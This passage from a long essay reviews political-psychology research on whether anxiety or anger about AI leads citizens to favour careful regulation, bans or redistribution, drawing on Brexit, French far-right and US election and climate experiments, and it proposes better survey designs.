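A good survey would first ask people to describe their feelings about AI in their own words, before any question about a scandal or a policy influenced them. It would then ask how angry, outraged, anxious and afraid they felt, each on the same scale from "not at all" to "extremely". Using two words for each emotion would help because, as the British polls show, people who accept one word may reject a close synonym.

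The survey would then ask anyone who reported a negative feeling whether it was about the technology, the companies that make it, the government, their employer or other people who use it. It would ask those who were both angry and anxious which feeling was stronger. It should ask separately who is responsible for the harm and whether anyone can prevent it, because a person can blame a company without being angry at it.

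The same people should also rate their anger and anxiety about something unrelated, such as the cost of living, because we learn little about AI from someone who is extremely angry about everything. Of the 1,320 adults in Annenberg's summer survey, 1,241 had also taken part in the spring, so pollsters can question the same people more than once. Asking the emotion questions each time would show whether newly angry people had been anxious first.

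Pollsters who can't afford a new survey could ask half of their sample Navigator's question and the other half the same question with "more angry than anxious or hopeful" as an extra answer. If 40% of the first group chose "more anxious" but only 25% of the second did, about 15% of adults would have been choosing "anxious" because the question didn't offer "angry".

Pollsters should publish how many people report each combination of emotions, as well as the total for each emotion. Measuring anger in a small group is more expensive than measuring it in the whole population. To estimate the share who are angry to within five percentage points, a pollster needs about 385 people from the group. If the group makes up 2% of adults, as media and marketing workers did in YouGov's sample, an ordinary random poll would have to reach more than 19,000 people to find enough of them. Recruiting through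 a trade union would be cheaper, but the members who answer might be the angriest.

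## Does anxiety make citizens more careful than anger does?

A poll finding that Americans are more anxious than angry about AI would support the forecast of careful oversight only if anxious people think about politics more carefully than angry people do. Careful thinking could mean looking up more information, reading both sides, weighing pros and cons or being readier to change one's mind, and a person can do any one of these without the others. Political psychologists have looked for all four, mostly in elections, referendums and the aftermath of terrorist attacks.

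### Whether anxious people look for more information

The best evidence for the hopeful view comes from two experiments on the 2004 presidential race between George W. Bush and John Kerry, reported in *Is a Worried Citizen a Good Citizen?* (Valentino, Hutchings and colleagues, 2008). In the first, participants answered questions designed to make them anxious, angry or enthusiastic, or to keep them calm. They could then look up information about the candidates online.

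All three emotional groups said they were more interested in the campaign than the calm group did, and anxiety had the strongest effect on how much attention people said they would pay. But Valentino and colleagues found that anger reduced the total amount of information people sought, and University of Michigan's *Powerful emotions affect how voters seek political information* (2008) reports that all three emotions reduced the time people spent looking. Nicholas Valentino, the lead author, suggested that strong emotions might distract people from the search. Anxious people may have had an advantage over angry people in this experiment, but not over calm ones.

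The second experiment is more encouraging: participants saw realistic political threats that set off several emotions at once, and only anxiety led to more information seeking and learning. But the researchers controlled only the threat, not how each person reacted to it. People who became anxious may have cared more about the election to begin with, or the threat itself may have given them a reason to read more.

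Valentino told the university that "Outrage, perhaps, is more damaging than fear" to hopes of an informed public. This is a reason to worry about anger even if anxiety does nothing to improve judgement.

People can also look for information for different reasons. In a related study by the same team, participants could visit only the two candidates' websites, and 49% looked at both. Among people who supported a party, 56% looked at the opposing candidate's information. According to the University of Michigan's *People seek balanced political information to defend their positions*, they did so to prepare for an argument. Someone who opposes AI might read an AI company's safety policy for the same reason. Outside a laboratory, people can also stop reading and do something else.

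What anxious people choose to read also matters. Albertson and Gadarian (2015) argue in *Anxiety, Immigration, and the Search for Information* that anxiety makes citizens want to learn but also draws them to threatening news. A person alarmed by a story about an AI agent breaking into a company's computers might read ten more stories about break-ins and nothing about how testers examine such agents. They would know more about AI but might have a less accurate idea of how often agents misbehave. Roseman raised a similar objection to affective intelligence theory.

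Some recent work is more favourable to anxiety. University of Florida's *New Studies* describes research in which anxious people tended to seek more information, and through this felt better able to understand and take part in politics. This is an association, however, and it may arise because people who already follow politics closely find more in it to be anxious about.

### Renegotiate or leave

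Before the Brexit referendum, British people who disliked the European Union could ask for better terms or ask to leave. That choice is the closest parallel in the research to choosing between regulating AI and banning it. In *Fear, anger and enthusiasm about the EU*, Vasilopoulou and Wagner surveyed 3,000 people online in April and May 2015, about fourteen months before the vote. Respondents picked up to four of nine words to describe how they felt about Britain's membership. The researchers counted people as anxious if they chose "uneasy" or "afraid", and as angry if they chose "angry" or "disgusted".

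On this measure, 36% of respondents were anxious but not angry, 6% were angry but not anxious, and 16% were both, so nearly three-quarters of the angry people were also anxious. Most of the anxiety was mild. Since 49% of respondents chose "uneasy", few can have counted as anxious only because they chose "afraid".

Respondents then rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed that the UK should renegotiate its terms of EU membership, and that it should leave regardless of any renegotiation. The table shows the difference each feeling made, in points on that scale, among people who were similar in their other feelings, views of the EU, party sympathies, age, income and many other characteristics.

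| Feeling about EU membership | Support for renegotiating | Support for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +0.34 | −0.04 |
| Anger | −0.03 | +0.75 |
| Enthusiasm | −0.05 | −0.38 |

The figures for anxiety and renegotiation, anger and leaving, and enthusiasm and leaving are statistically significant, and the others are close to zero. Anxious people wanted new terms and angry people wanted to leave, as the theories predict. But anxious people were no more opposed to leaving than similar people who were not anxious. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, anxiety will increase support for regulation without reducing support for a ban.

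The survey also bears on whether anxious people weigh costs and benefits. Respondents rated their agreement that Britain had "greatly benefited" from membership. The researchers then estimated how much more a person wanted to leave for each extra point of doubt about those benefits:

effect of one point of doubt = 0.508 + 0.037 (if anxious) − 0.178 (if angry) − 0.211 (if enthusiastic) − 0.039 (if indifferent).

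Complete doubt is six points above no doubt, so multiplying by six gives the largest difference doubt could make.

| Feelings | Effect of one point of doubt | Effect of going from no doubt to complete doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Anxious only | 0.545 | 3.3 points |
| Indifferent only | 0.469 | 2.8 points |
| Anxious and angry | 0.367 | 2.2 points |
| Angry only | 0.330 | 2.0 points |
| Enthusiastic only | 0.297 | 1.8 points |

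In *Emotions and Brexit*, Wagner and Vasilopoulou's summary for general readers, anxious people's views on leaving the EU depended more on whether they thought membership was worthwhile. Those who thought it was and those who didn't differed by roughly 3 points among anxious people, compared with 2 among angry or enthusiastic people. Indifferent people were closer to the anxious group than to the angry one, so much of the difference between anxious and angry people seems to exist because anger went with less attention to benefits, and only a little because anxiety went with more. People who were both anxious and angry far outnumbered those who were only angry, and showed much the same pattern as the angry group.

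These data are correlational, so the emotions may not have caused any of the differences. Someone who had decided years earlier that Britain should leave would have been angry that it was still a member, and would have had little reason to keep reconsidering the benefits. The scale could also have produced part of the gap. Doubts about the benefits seemed to matter least among angry people and enthusiastic people. Many angry people probably gave answers near 7 already, so further doubt could not push them much higher, and many enthusiastic people probably gave answers near 1. Vasilopoulou and Wagner call for experiments and for surveys that follow the same people over time.

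The researchers also looked for a sign that anxious people had learned more. They asked whether the EU should have more authority in each of nineteen policy areas, from farming to defence, and measured how much each person's answers varied. Anxious people gave more varied answers and angry people more uniform ones, which would make sense if anxious people had read about the separate policies. But enthusiastic people's answers varied at least as much, although the researchers had expected them to resemble angry people's. Uniform answers can also come from careful thought. A person who believes that only national parliaments should make law will oppose EU authority over both farming and defence, just as someone who objects to all automated decisions about people will oppose AI in both courts and hospitals.

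The comparison with AI has a further weakness, because it isn't obvious which choice about AI is the risky one. Leaving the EU was plainly risky, so anxious people, who avoid risk, had a reason to prefer renegotiation. An earlier study by Garry, which Vasilopoulou and Wagner set out to extend, found that fearful citizens were more likely to vote Yes in an Irish referendum on an EU treaty, where campaigners had succeeded in making a No vote look like the risky choice. If voters come to see continued AI development as the risky choice, a cautious person could well prefer a ban.

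Britain's EU referendum also gives reason to doubt that an anxious public will choose the moderate option. In 2015, Wagner and Vasilopoulou found that 51% of people were anxious about EU membership and 23% were angry, and in 2016 a majority of voters chose to leave. Feelings may have changed by then, and angry people may have been more likely to vote. The ballot also offered only two options, remaining or leaving, so people who wanted a different relationship with the EU had to choose between them. The alternatives also mattered in the AI Policy Institute's polling, where a ban on more powerful AI lost heavily to safety standards but easily beat no regulation.

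### Fear, anger and the far right in France

The French research in Marcus's essay provides the most striking evidence that anxiety and anger have opposite effects, and it has drawn the sharpest criticism. Between one and two weeks after the Paris attacks of 13 November 2015, pollsters questioned 24,369 people, of whom 20,460 answered again early in 2016. The first round measured fear with three words and anger with four: the French for anger, hatred, bitterness and resentment (Marcus, Valentino and colleagues, 2019, *Applying the Theory of Affective Intelligence to Support for Authoritarian Policies*). In the second round, pollsters asked how people had voted in the regional elections held a few weeks after the attacks.

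*Fear, Anger, and Voting for the Far Right*, by Vasilopoulos and colleagues, reports that more fearful people were more likely to support the far-right Front National, but that among equally angry people, the more fearful were more likely to vote against it. Fear reduced support most, and anger increased it most, among far-right and authoritarian voters, whom one would expect to be the party's most loyal. Affective intelligence theory predicts both patterns. Marcus adds in an essay for the SSRC that the researchers found nearly the same pattern in the 2017 presidential election, when they asked people how they felt about "France today".

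The reversal didn't appear when Marcus and colleagues studied the 2014 European election, using people's feelings about the French economy. Anger again made right-wing voters more likely to support the Front National, but fear had no statistically significant effect. The estimates of fear's effect on left-wing and centre-right voters pointed towards more support for the party.

The psychologist John Jost objected to the way the researchers had separated the two emotions. In *Anger and Authoritarianism Mediate the Effects of Fear on Support* (2019), he argued that fear increased support for the far right by making people angrier and more authoritarian. If he is right, holding anger constant hides fear's main effect.

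Two simple diagrams show the disagreement, with each arrow meaning "causes":

- **Side by side:** attack → fear → vote, and separately attack → anger → vote.
- **In sequence:** attack → fear → anger → vote, with perhaps a smaller direct effect of fear → vote.

In the side-by-side version, people who react strongly to an attack tend to feel both fear and anger, so a researcher has to hold anger constant to avoid attributing its effect on the vote to fear. In the sequential version, anger is one of the results of fear, so holding it constant removes any effect that fear has on the vote through anger. This is like asking whether rain causes accidents while comparing only equally wet roads. Rain might appear to have little effect, because the comparison excludes the main way it causes accidents.

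The arithmetic is the same in both versions:

T = D + a × b.

The relationship between fear and the vote when anger is ignored is T = D + ab, where D is the relationship when anger is held constant, a is how much anger rises with each point of fear, and b is how much the vote rises with each point of anger. Suppose that a is 0.6, b is 0.5 and D is −0.1. Then T is −0.1 + 0.3 = +0.2. These invented numbers reproduce the French reversal. Fear's true effect is −0.1 if the emotions arise side by side, but its total effect is +0.2 if fear produces the anger. Both explanations fit the same data, so further calculation with those data can't show which is correct.

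Holding anger constant can even make fear appear to reduce support for the Front National when it has no direct effect. Two voters might be equally angry after the attacks, one because the attacks terrified her and the other, who isn't frightened, because he has resented immigrants for years. His resentment makes him the more likely of the two to vote for the party. A researcher who compares them without knowing about the resentment will conclude that fear keeps people away from the party. The French researchers measured ideology and authoritarian values, which should reduce this problem. But if fear also makes people more authoritarian, as Jost argues, holding authoritarianism constant hides another part of fear's effect.

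Both sides agree that the order of the emotions matters. Marcus and colleagues write that leaving anger out would be valid if someone showed that one emotion came before the other, but they think the brain produces the two in parallel. The survey couldn't test this because it measured fear and anger at the same time. Vasilopoulos, Marcus and colleagues (2019) titled their rejoinder to Jost *Anger Mediates the Effects of Fear on Support for the Far Right*, a title that keeps part of his wording but does not mention authoritarianism.

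Whether anxiety about AI tends to turn into anger could matter more than how common each emotion is now. If it does, a public that is mostly anxious today could become angry, and campaigners who frighten people in the hope of getting careful rules might contribute to that shift. Gallup's surveys of young Americans can't settle whether this happens, because they don't show whether the newly angry were anxious before.

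### Being open to persuasion

Even if anxiety loosens people's political habits, they may not end up with more careful views. A French survey happened to question 1,524 people shortly before the January 2015 attacks, which included the killings at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, and again three weeks after. *Emotional Responses to the Charlie Hebdo Attacks* reports that anxious left-wing respondents moved towards authoritarian policies, but that anxiety produced no such change on the right. This is better evidence than a single survey, since the researchers could compare each person's views before and after.

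Marcus and colleagues present the shift as a sign of open-mindedness, because frightened left-wing voters were willing to reconsider their views after France's Socialist government proposed stricter security measures. But the questions went well beyond security, asking whether France should restore the death penalty, whether it had too many immigrants, whether it needed a strong leader who could ignore elections and parliament, and whether the army should run the country. People who became more favorable to these ideas had changed their minds, but it would be odd to say they had become more careful.

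In affective intelligence theory, anxious voters support whoever's proposals they find convincing. Marcus and colleagues say these voters may well move to the right if the far right makes the more credible case. Dolan (2024), in *untangling the complex relationship between anxiety and right wing populism*, describes a study that linked anxiety to two attitudes that seem to conflict, submission to authority and hostility towards elites. If anxiety makes people persuadable about AI, the hopeful forecast also depends on someone trustworthy offering them a good safety law before someone else offers them a bad one.

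### What happens when researchers pool the studies

A meta-analysis estimates the average effect across many studies, since any single study can mislead. In *A Meta-Analytic Assessment of the Effects of Emotions on Political Information Search*, Funck and Lau (2024) found that anger, anxiety and enthusiasm had weak but statistically reliable links to searching for information when people reported their own searching. When researchers observed the searching directly, the links with anxiety and enthusiasm disappeared.

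The same gap between words and behaviour appeared in Valentino's first experiment, where emotional people said they would pay more attention than they did. This matters for polls about AI too, because a worried person's claim that she follows AI news closely is poor evidence that she does, even if she believes it.

Funck and Lau also found little reliable evidence that emotions change how much voters rely on mental shortcuts, such as voting for a familiar party, or on more evidence-based criteria. This casts doubt on a central part of the hopeful argument and on the broader lesson of the Brexit survey, although choosing a candidate may differ from forming a view on a policy.

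Graf, Donath and colleagues (2024), in *The Associations Between Discrete Emotions and Political Learning*, defined learning broadly to include seeking information, paying attention to politics, discussing it and knowing more about it. They collected 486 results from 66 publications and could pool 259 of them. The statistically significant correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.13, and none of them involved anxiety.

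Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes along with variation in the other. A correlation of 0.05 therefore accounts for 0.25% of the differences in how much people learn, and a correlation of 0.13 for less than 2%. The main estimates are below, with the range of plausible values in brackets. "Positive feelings" here means energising ones, such as enthusiasm and hope.

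| Type of study | Emotion | Correlation with political learning | Variation accounted for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys at one point in time | Anxiety | 0.027 (−0.02 to 0.07) | 0.1% |
| | Anger | 0.061 (0.01 to 0.12) | 0.4% |
| | Positive feelings | 0.128 (0.06 to 0.19) | 1.6% |
| Experiments | Anxiety | 0.055 (−0.04 to 0.15) | 0.3% |
| | Anger | 0.109 (0.03 to 0.19) | 1.2% |
| | Positive feelings | 0.057 (−0.12 to 0.23) | 0.3% |

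Squaring a correlation can make a small effect look even smaller than it is, so it helps to compare percentages of people as well. Suppose half of a group is anxious, and we call the half who learn most the "learners". A correlation of 0.055 would mean that about 53% of the anxious people were learners, compared with 47% of the others. For anger, with a correlation of 0.109, the figures would be about 55% and 45%.

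By these estimates, the evidence that anger helps people learn is at least as strong as the evidence that anxiety does. Affective intelligence theory, which 42 of the 66 publications drew on, predicts the opposite. But the ranges for the two emotions overlap a great deal, so the results don't show that angry people learn more than anxious ones. Angry people may also learn one-sidedly. Graf and colleagues note that in some studies, anger was linked to more learning particularly when the information agreed with what people already thought.

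Defenders of the theory can point to several limits in this meta-analysis:

- Many studies did not report their results in a form that the researchers could pool, and Valentino's experiments of 2008 were among those left out.
- Smaller experiments found weaker effects of anxiety, the reverse of what usually happens when journals reject disappointing results. A statistical adjustment for this raises the correlation in experiments to about 0.18, or roughly 3% of the variation. In one-off surveys, the same adjustment gives only about 0.07.
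- The correlations for anxiety do not hold anger constant. If anger reduces learning, it could hide a benefit of anxiety in people who feel both.

The last of these points would matter a lot in a test of the theory, but it matters less in a forecast about AI. Many people who are anxious about AI are probably also angry, and politicians have to deal with them as they are. Whether worried people in general know more about AI is therefore a more useful question than whether they would know more if they weren't also angry.

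The studies also have little to do with new technology. About half of the 486 results concerned election campaigns or candidates, and 30% concerned particular policy issues, such as immigration, health and terrorism. About 71% of the studies took place in the United States, which suits a forecast about American politics. A voter can learn about a candidate from a short article, but learning whether a test for dangerous AI capabilities works takes much longer, and even experts disagree. Anxiety might therefore lead people to learn less about AI than it does about elections. It could also lead them to learn more, because most people already know what they think of the main parties but are still making up their minds about AI.

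### How much difference a calmer public would make

The evidence is consistent with angry people being somewhat harder to sway with arguments about costs and benefits, and anxious people being somewhat easier to persuade. We can use the Brexit survey to estimate roughly how much this could matter if we assume that the emotions caused the differences it found and that the same figures apply to AI.

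Suppose a public debate lowers everyone's estimate of how much good a proposed ban on AI would do by one point on a seven-point scale. Support for the ban would fall by about 0.55 points among people who were only anxious and 0.33 among people who were only angry. About 30% of American adults are angry about AI. If all of them stopped being angry and nothing else about them changed, the average fall in support would grow by 0.30 × 0.178, or about 0.05 points. Even on assumptions that favour the hopeful forecast, the public's mood would affect the result much less than the quality of the arguments and the number of people who heard them.

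These studies also have not shown that anxious people accept the remedies experts recommend, which the hopeful forecast assumes as well. The Brexit survey and the French studies did not test whether people deferred to expert advice. Golin and Rauh's experiment on automation came closer to testing this, but an expert source made no clear difference.

Polls about AI offer little evidence that worry leads people to learn more about it. The people who use AI least are the most anxious about it, but they may be reading about it instead, and trying AI may make people less anxious. When most people in a poll say they are worried about AI, a legislator cannot tell from this whether they have compared the possible rules or would recognise a good one.

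## Does anger change which policies people support?

Anger could change what people want from government even if it has little effect on how carefully they think. Researchers have tested this by making some people angry and comparing their policy views with other people's. Most of these experiments concerned terrorism, wildfires or elections, so the findings apply only indirectly to AI.

### Anger and the sense of danger

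*Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, the national study done after the September 11 attacks, found that frightened and angry people preferred different policies. Frightened people also planned more precautions and angry people fewer, whether the researchers had induced the emotion or people already felt it. Men gave less pessimistic risk estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60 to 80% of that gap.

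If the same happens with AI, anger could make people more hostile to AI companies and less worried about accidents. In the hospital example, an angry reader who wants the company fined may also blame one bad manager and see little need to test other companies' agents. A campaigner who makes people angry at AI billionaires could win supporters who don't think a catastrophe is likely.

There are reasons to doubt that anger at an AI company makes its product seem safer. People may be angry because they think the product is dangerous. Lerner and Tiedens also found that angry people are optimistic mainly about their own prospects.

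If anger makes people see less risk in AI, it would probably affect which policies they support. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing its development and banning advanced systems. People who trusted the government were also more likely to favour regulation, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology were less likely to. Anger at AI companies could therefore both raise support for restrictions, by reducing trust in the companies, and lower it, by making AI seem less dangerous.

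The survey is old and correlational, and newer data support only part of its findings. Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country survey of December 2025 also found that people who saw AI as risky were more supportive of regulation. But trust in technology firms, trust in government and political ideology made no clear difference. They asked whether AI requires regulation at all, not whether governments should slow or ban it, which may explain some of the disagreement between the two surveys. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of attitudes to EU rules, found that people who feared AI might become uncontrollable were more concerned that there was too little regulation.

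### An experiment before the 2024 election

The most detailed evidence on anger and policy comes from the economists Yann Algan, Eva Davoine, Thomas Renault and Stefanie Stantcheva. Their 2025 draft, *Emotions and Policy Views*, which they marked as incomplete, describes two online experiments. The later version, *The Rise of Anger* (2026), keeps the main conclusions. The effect sizes in this section come from the 2025 draft.

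The first experiment involved about 3,800 Americans in the days before the November 2024 presidential election. One group watched two one-minute videos. The first was about a deadly California wildfire that started because the electricity company PG&E had failed to maintain old equipment. The second explained that the company had received only a small fine and that a state regulator had withheld evidence. Before each set of policy questions, this group also answered an angrily worded question, such as what made them "really angry and revolted" about trade with countries like China. A control group watched no video and answered neutral questions.

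The treatment raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations and outrage by 0.78, but also sadness by 0.49 and fear by 0.26. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread. Each policy score in the table is the sum of the standardised answers to three to five questions.

| Score | Change after the angry videos and questions | Size compared with the gap between Trump and Harris voters |
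|---|---|---|
| Pessimism about trade | +0.33 | 48%, towards Trump voters |
| Opposition to free trade | +0.19 | 15%, towards Trump voters |
| Support for limiting immigration | +0.22 | 14%, towards Trump voters |
| Belief that redistribution is justified | +0.23 | 11%, towards Harris voters |
| Support for redistributive policies | +0.35 | 11%, towards Harris voters |
| Anti-democratic attitudes | +0.04 | No clear change |

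The last column means that if Trump voters averaged 0 in support for redistributive policies and Harris voters averaged 100, the treatment would have moved people up by about 11 points. That is a large effect for two minutes of video and a few questions, though the result for opposition to free trade was only borderline statistically significant.

The treatment made people more protectionist, more opposed to immigration and more in favour of redistribution, so it did not push them consistently to the left or to the right. These positions are close to what the "Substituters" in the survey by Borwein, Magistro and colleagues wanted. The treatment had no clear effect on views about abortion, guns or the MeToo movement, so anger doesn't seem to harden every opinion.

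On individual questions, support rose for a higher minimum tax on corporations (by 0.12 standard deviations) and, less certainly, for a ban on price gouging (0.09), both of which are aimed at companies. Support for higher taxes on top incomes rose by 0.07, which could be chance. These three figures are too close together to show that people cared more about punishing companies than about taxing the rich, though we would expect that after a film about a negligent company. Support for a 60% tariff on Chinese goods did not change, even though the researchers had just invited people to be angry about trade with China.

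### What the videos may have taught people

Algan and colleagues argue that the wildfire videos had nothing to do with the policies in the survey, so any change in support for those policies must come from emotion. This is convincing for immigration but much less so for taxes on companies. The second video, about the small fine, came immediately before the questions on tax and redistribution. A calm person who learned that a company had been only lightly punished for causing deaths might also decide that companies are treated too leniently.

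One group answered the angry questions without seeing the videos, and its support for redistribution hardly changed (+0.04). This might seem to show that the information in the videos did the work. But the questions alone raised anger by only 0.11 standard deviations, about a sixth as much as the full treatment. If support for redistribution rises in proportion to anger, we should expect a change of

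0.35 × 0.11 ÷ 0.70 ≈ 0.06.

The result was 0.04, with a margin of error of about 0.25. It is equally consistent with anger having an effect and with information accounting for the whole effect.

The experiment also can't separate the effect of anger from the effects of fear or sadness, because it raised all three. Anger rose most, but that doesn't prove that anger changed people's views.

### Anger and fear compared

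The second experiment tried to separate the two emotions, using climate policy. It ran in November and December 2024, and the main comparisons involve about 3,000 people. One group again watched the PG&E videos. Another watched frightening videos that blamed nobody, showing a woman trapped in her car during a forest fire and another speaking to firefighters from her burning home. A third group watched calm landscapes, and a fourth watched nothing. The table compares the first two groups with the group that watched nothing. The emotions are in standard deviations, and the other rows are again sums of several answers.

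| Outcome | Anger videos | Fear videos |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | +1.29 | +0.55 |
| Fear | +0.51 | +1.18 |
| Disgust | +1.26 | +0.23 |
| Sadness | +1.22 | +1.29 |
| General concern about climate change | +0.38 | +0.05 |
| Support for climate policies | +0.72 | +0.17 |
| Support for redistributive climate policies | +0.25 | +0.10 |
| Willingness to change one's own behaviour | +0.23 | +0.13 |

All four changes in climate views after the anger videos were statistically significant, ranging from 12% to 24% of the gap between Trump and Harris voters. None of the changes after the fear videos was significant, but that doesn't by itself show that the two kinds of video had different effects. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the anger videos clearly did more than the fear videos for general concern, probably did more for support for climate policies, and may have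 done no more for the other two outcomes. The fear videos did affect answers to some individual questions, making people more willing to fly less and more likely to say that everyone should. Flying less is a precaution, and fear also encouraged precautions after September 11.

Each set of videos raised both emotions, so we can't simply read off the effect of either one. If we assume that the videos worked only through anger and fear, and that the effects add up, we can solve for both. Let *a* be the effect of one standard deviation of anger on support for climate policies, and *f* the effect of one standard deviation of fear:

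1.29*a* + 0.51*f* = 0.72

0.55*a* + 1.18*f* = 0.17

The solution is *a* ≈ 0.61 for anger and *f* ≈ −0.14 for fear. The fear figure is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, so the small rise after the fear videos could have come entirely from the anger they also caused.

That assumption is doubtful, because the anger videos named a company that had caused a fire and described what it had done wrong, while the fear videos contained nothing comparable. Someone who has just learned that human negligence started a fire may be readier to say that humans cause climate change, whatever they feel. The anger videos also raised disgust far more than the fear videos did, so disgust is another possible explanation. Both sets of videos raised sadness by about the same amount, which rules out sadness.

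Which climate policies angry people supported matters for a forecast about AI. Anger raised support for the Paris climate agreement by 0.12 standard deviations, for a ban on combustion-engine cars by 0.10, and for a carbon tax that pays cash back to households by 0.09. These effects are practically the same, although the policies are an international agreement, a ban and a redistributive tax. Anger seems to have raised support for any measure that might help, and the experiment gives no sign that angry people prefer bans to other measures.

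Some of the difference from the control group may come from people dropping out. Algan and colleagues removed anyone who didn't watch a whole video, about 15% of the initial sample, but the control group had no video to watch. If climate sceptics were more likely to stop watching, the people who remained would be more supportive of climate policy for reasons unrelated to anger. The registry entry, *Emotions and Policy Views on Climate Change* (Algan, Davoine and Stantcheva, 2025), records that dropout rates differed between groups. Dropout should distort the comparison between anger and fear less, since both groups had videos to watch.

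Algan, Davoine and Stantcheva registered both experiments in *Emotions and Policy* (2025) after they had finished collecting the data. They registered the climate experiment in January 2025, a month after data collection ended, and the election experiment in February 2025, more than three months after it ended. The draft nevertheless calls both experiments preregistered, which would mean that the researchers recorded their plans in advance. The registrations don't rule out that the team chose its comparisons after seeing the results. The climate registration also lists eight groups, including some who watched both a factual video and an emotional one, but the draft describes only four.

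In surveys of climate attitudes, Myers, Roser-Renouf and Leiserowitz (*Emotional signatures of climate policy support*) found that fear was most closely associated with support for regulation, such as stricter emissions standards, while anger and guilt were associated with support for policies that cost people money personally. If the same were true of AI, support for safety standards would be tied more closely to fear than to anger. Gradidge (2026), in *Fear motivates and dread stalls*, distinguishes fear from dread, which most studies combine. According to a press release on the research, *Climate policy support is linked to emotions* (2026), fear predicted more support for climate policies among 418 people in Britain, and dread predicted less. People who think an AI catastrophe is inevitable might similarly see no point in regulation. These findings are correlations, however, and people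 who already support climate policy have more reason to be afraid of climate change.

### Whom people blame

In an older experiment, *Emotional Policy*, Small and Lerner (2008) studied how anger and sadness from people's own lives affected their decisions about a welfare case. Angry participants reduced the amount of government assistance, while sad participants increased it, according to Harvard Kennedy School (2009).

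This seems to contradict the finding that angry people want more redistribution. One possible explanation is that people in the election experiment also became sadder, and that sadness rather than anger made them more generous. The climate experiment counts against this explanation, though not decisively. Both sets of videos made people equally sad, but only the anger videos clearly increased support for redistributive climate policies.

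Another explanation is that people were judging different targets. Anger makes people look for causes. In *Emotion Priming and Attributions for Terrorism*, Small, Lerner and Fischhoff found that Americans thinking about September 11 gave more causal explanations for the attacks if the researchers had made them angry than if they had been made sad. In the welfare experiment, the most obvious person to blame was the one asking for help. In the PG&E videos, it was a rich company and the officials who protected it. Anger could therefore increase support for redistribution when people direct it at the powerful, but reduce that support when they direct it at the recipient.

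This fits one detail of the election experiment. Appraisal-tendency theory predicts that angry people will hold individuals responsible for what happens to them, including poverty. But people who had seen the videos became more likely to say that poverty comes from circumstances beyond a person's control, possibly because they had someone other than the poor to blame.

However, Small and Lerner's participants were angry about something unrelated to welfare recipients, and that anger then affected how they judged the case. So we need to know both whom people are angry at and who looks responsible in the policy question. No experiment has directly compared these two factors. A researcher could make half the participants angry at a company and half angry about something in their own lives, then ask all of them about a tax on companies and a payment to the unemployed. If the target of the anger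 explains the difference, people angry at the company should support both measures, and people angry about their own lives should support the tax but not the payment.

Anger about AI could split support for measures that are usually proposed together. A tax on AI companies draws attention to the companies, while a monthly payment to people who have lost their jobs draws attention to the recipients. An angry voter could support the tax but oppose the payment, asking why a 35-year-old copywriter hasn't retrained. Support for the payment would then depend partly on how politicians describe the recipients. In the climate experiment, the anger videos increased support for funding minority groups that suffer most from pollution, so angry people will apparently help those they see as victims. Angry voters may be more willing to help the copywriter if politicians say that a company took the copywriter's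 work to train its model than if they say the copywriter needs benefits.

### Whether the effects last

These experiments measured people's views within minutes of making them angry. In slides for a later talk, Algan and colleagues say that the effects are probably short-lived but that this hardly matters if public debate keeps making people angry.

American political debate contains a lot of anger. *The Rise of Anger* used a language model to classify the emotions in political writing and speech. Between 2013 and 2025, the share of angry sentences about policy rose by 35% in voters' tweets and by 72% in tweets by members of Congress. Anger in speeches on the floor of Congress is at its highest level in 150 years. Angry tweets from either group got about 60% more retweets than tweets with no emotion.

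Fear spreads less well than anger. In the 2025 draft, angry tweets about climate change got about 50% more retweets than unemotional ones from the same user, and fearful tweets got about 19% more. In tweets from the parties' official accounts, fear made no reliable difference. A politician who wants attention for an AI bill therefore has a reason to blame someone rather than warn of a danger. But people may retweet an angry message because of the outrageous thing it reports rather than its anger. Retweets also mostly show that people already agreed, and don't measure how many changed their minds.

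### Violence and respect for democracy

The attacks of April 2026 raise the question of whether anger makes people more accepting of violence. Lawall, Michalaki and Tsakiris tested this in *Angry losers?* (2026) with Americans whose party had just lost an election. Before collecting data, they registered the hypotheses that anger and worry would each increase support for political violence and weaken support for democratic norms.

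The first experiment took place after the 2022 midterm elections and included 705 Republicans and Democrats. The second took place after the 2024 presidential election and included 1,077 Democrats. Participants in the emotional groups read a news article about their party's defeat along with angry or worried reactions from other citizens, then wrote about their own feelings. In 2022, the comparison group read an unrelated article. In 2024, it read the same election news without the reactions, so any difference would have to come from the emotional material.

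The reminders made people angrier and more worried, but neither experiment found any effect on support for violence or for democratic norms. Similarly, Algan and colleagues found that their videos did not increase anti-democratic attitudes. These results offer some reassurance that angry campaigning against AI companies will not make ordinary people approve of firebombing.

This finding is limited comfort, because Lawall and colleagues planned their samples to detect effects of 0.2 standard deviations and would often miss smaller ones. Most of the effects that Algan and colleagues found on single policy questions were about half that size. The participants were also younger and better educated than typical partisans. Above all, an average over a thousand people is very weak evidence about the one person in several million who might attack an executive's home. Angry rhetoric could push a few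 unstable people towards violence without an experiment finding any change in average attitudes.

### Experiments about AI itself

A search of research preprints found no experiment that made people angry or anxious about AI and then measured which policies they wanted. The experiments on automation risk were not designed to make participants angry.

The closest evidence comes from *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), in which researchers told some Americans about political campaigns' deceptive uses of AI. In one experiment, those who were told felt they had less personal control, favoured stricter oversight of AI in elections and were more likely to put safety before innovation. They were also more likely to support completely stopping the development and use of AI. Another experiment found more support for halting AI development too. Even in the control group, 39% of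 Republicans and 28% of Democrats supported a ban.

A single piece of bad news therefore increased support for both oversight and a total ban, much as the PG&E videos increased support for very different climate policies. But the news gave people information, and we can't tell which emotion it caused. Losing a sense of control is typical of anxiety, while learning that a campaign has deceived voters gives people someone to be angry at.

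The 2024 version of *Angry losers?* offers a way to separate the emotion from the facts. Participants in an AI experiment could all read the same article about an AI agent that damaged a hospital's records. One group would also see angry comments from other readers, another would see worried comments, and a third would see none. The comments could not add new facts about the company. Participants would then choose between independent testing, a ban on such agents, a tax to support the clerks who lost their jobs, and no new law. Having to choose would prevent angry participants from supporting everything, as those in the climate experiment seem to have done.

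## What earlier backlashes against technology led to

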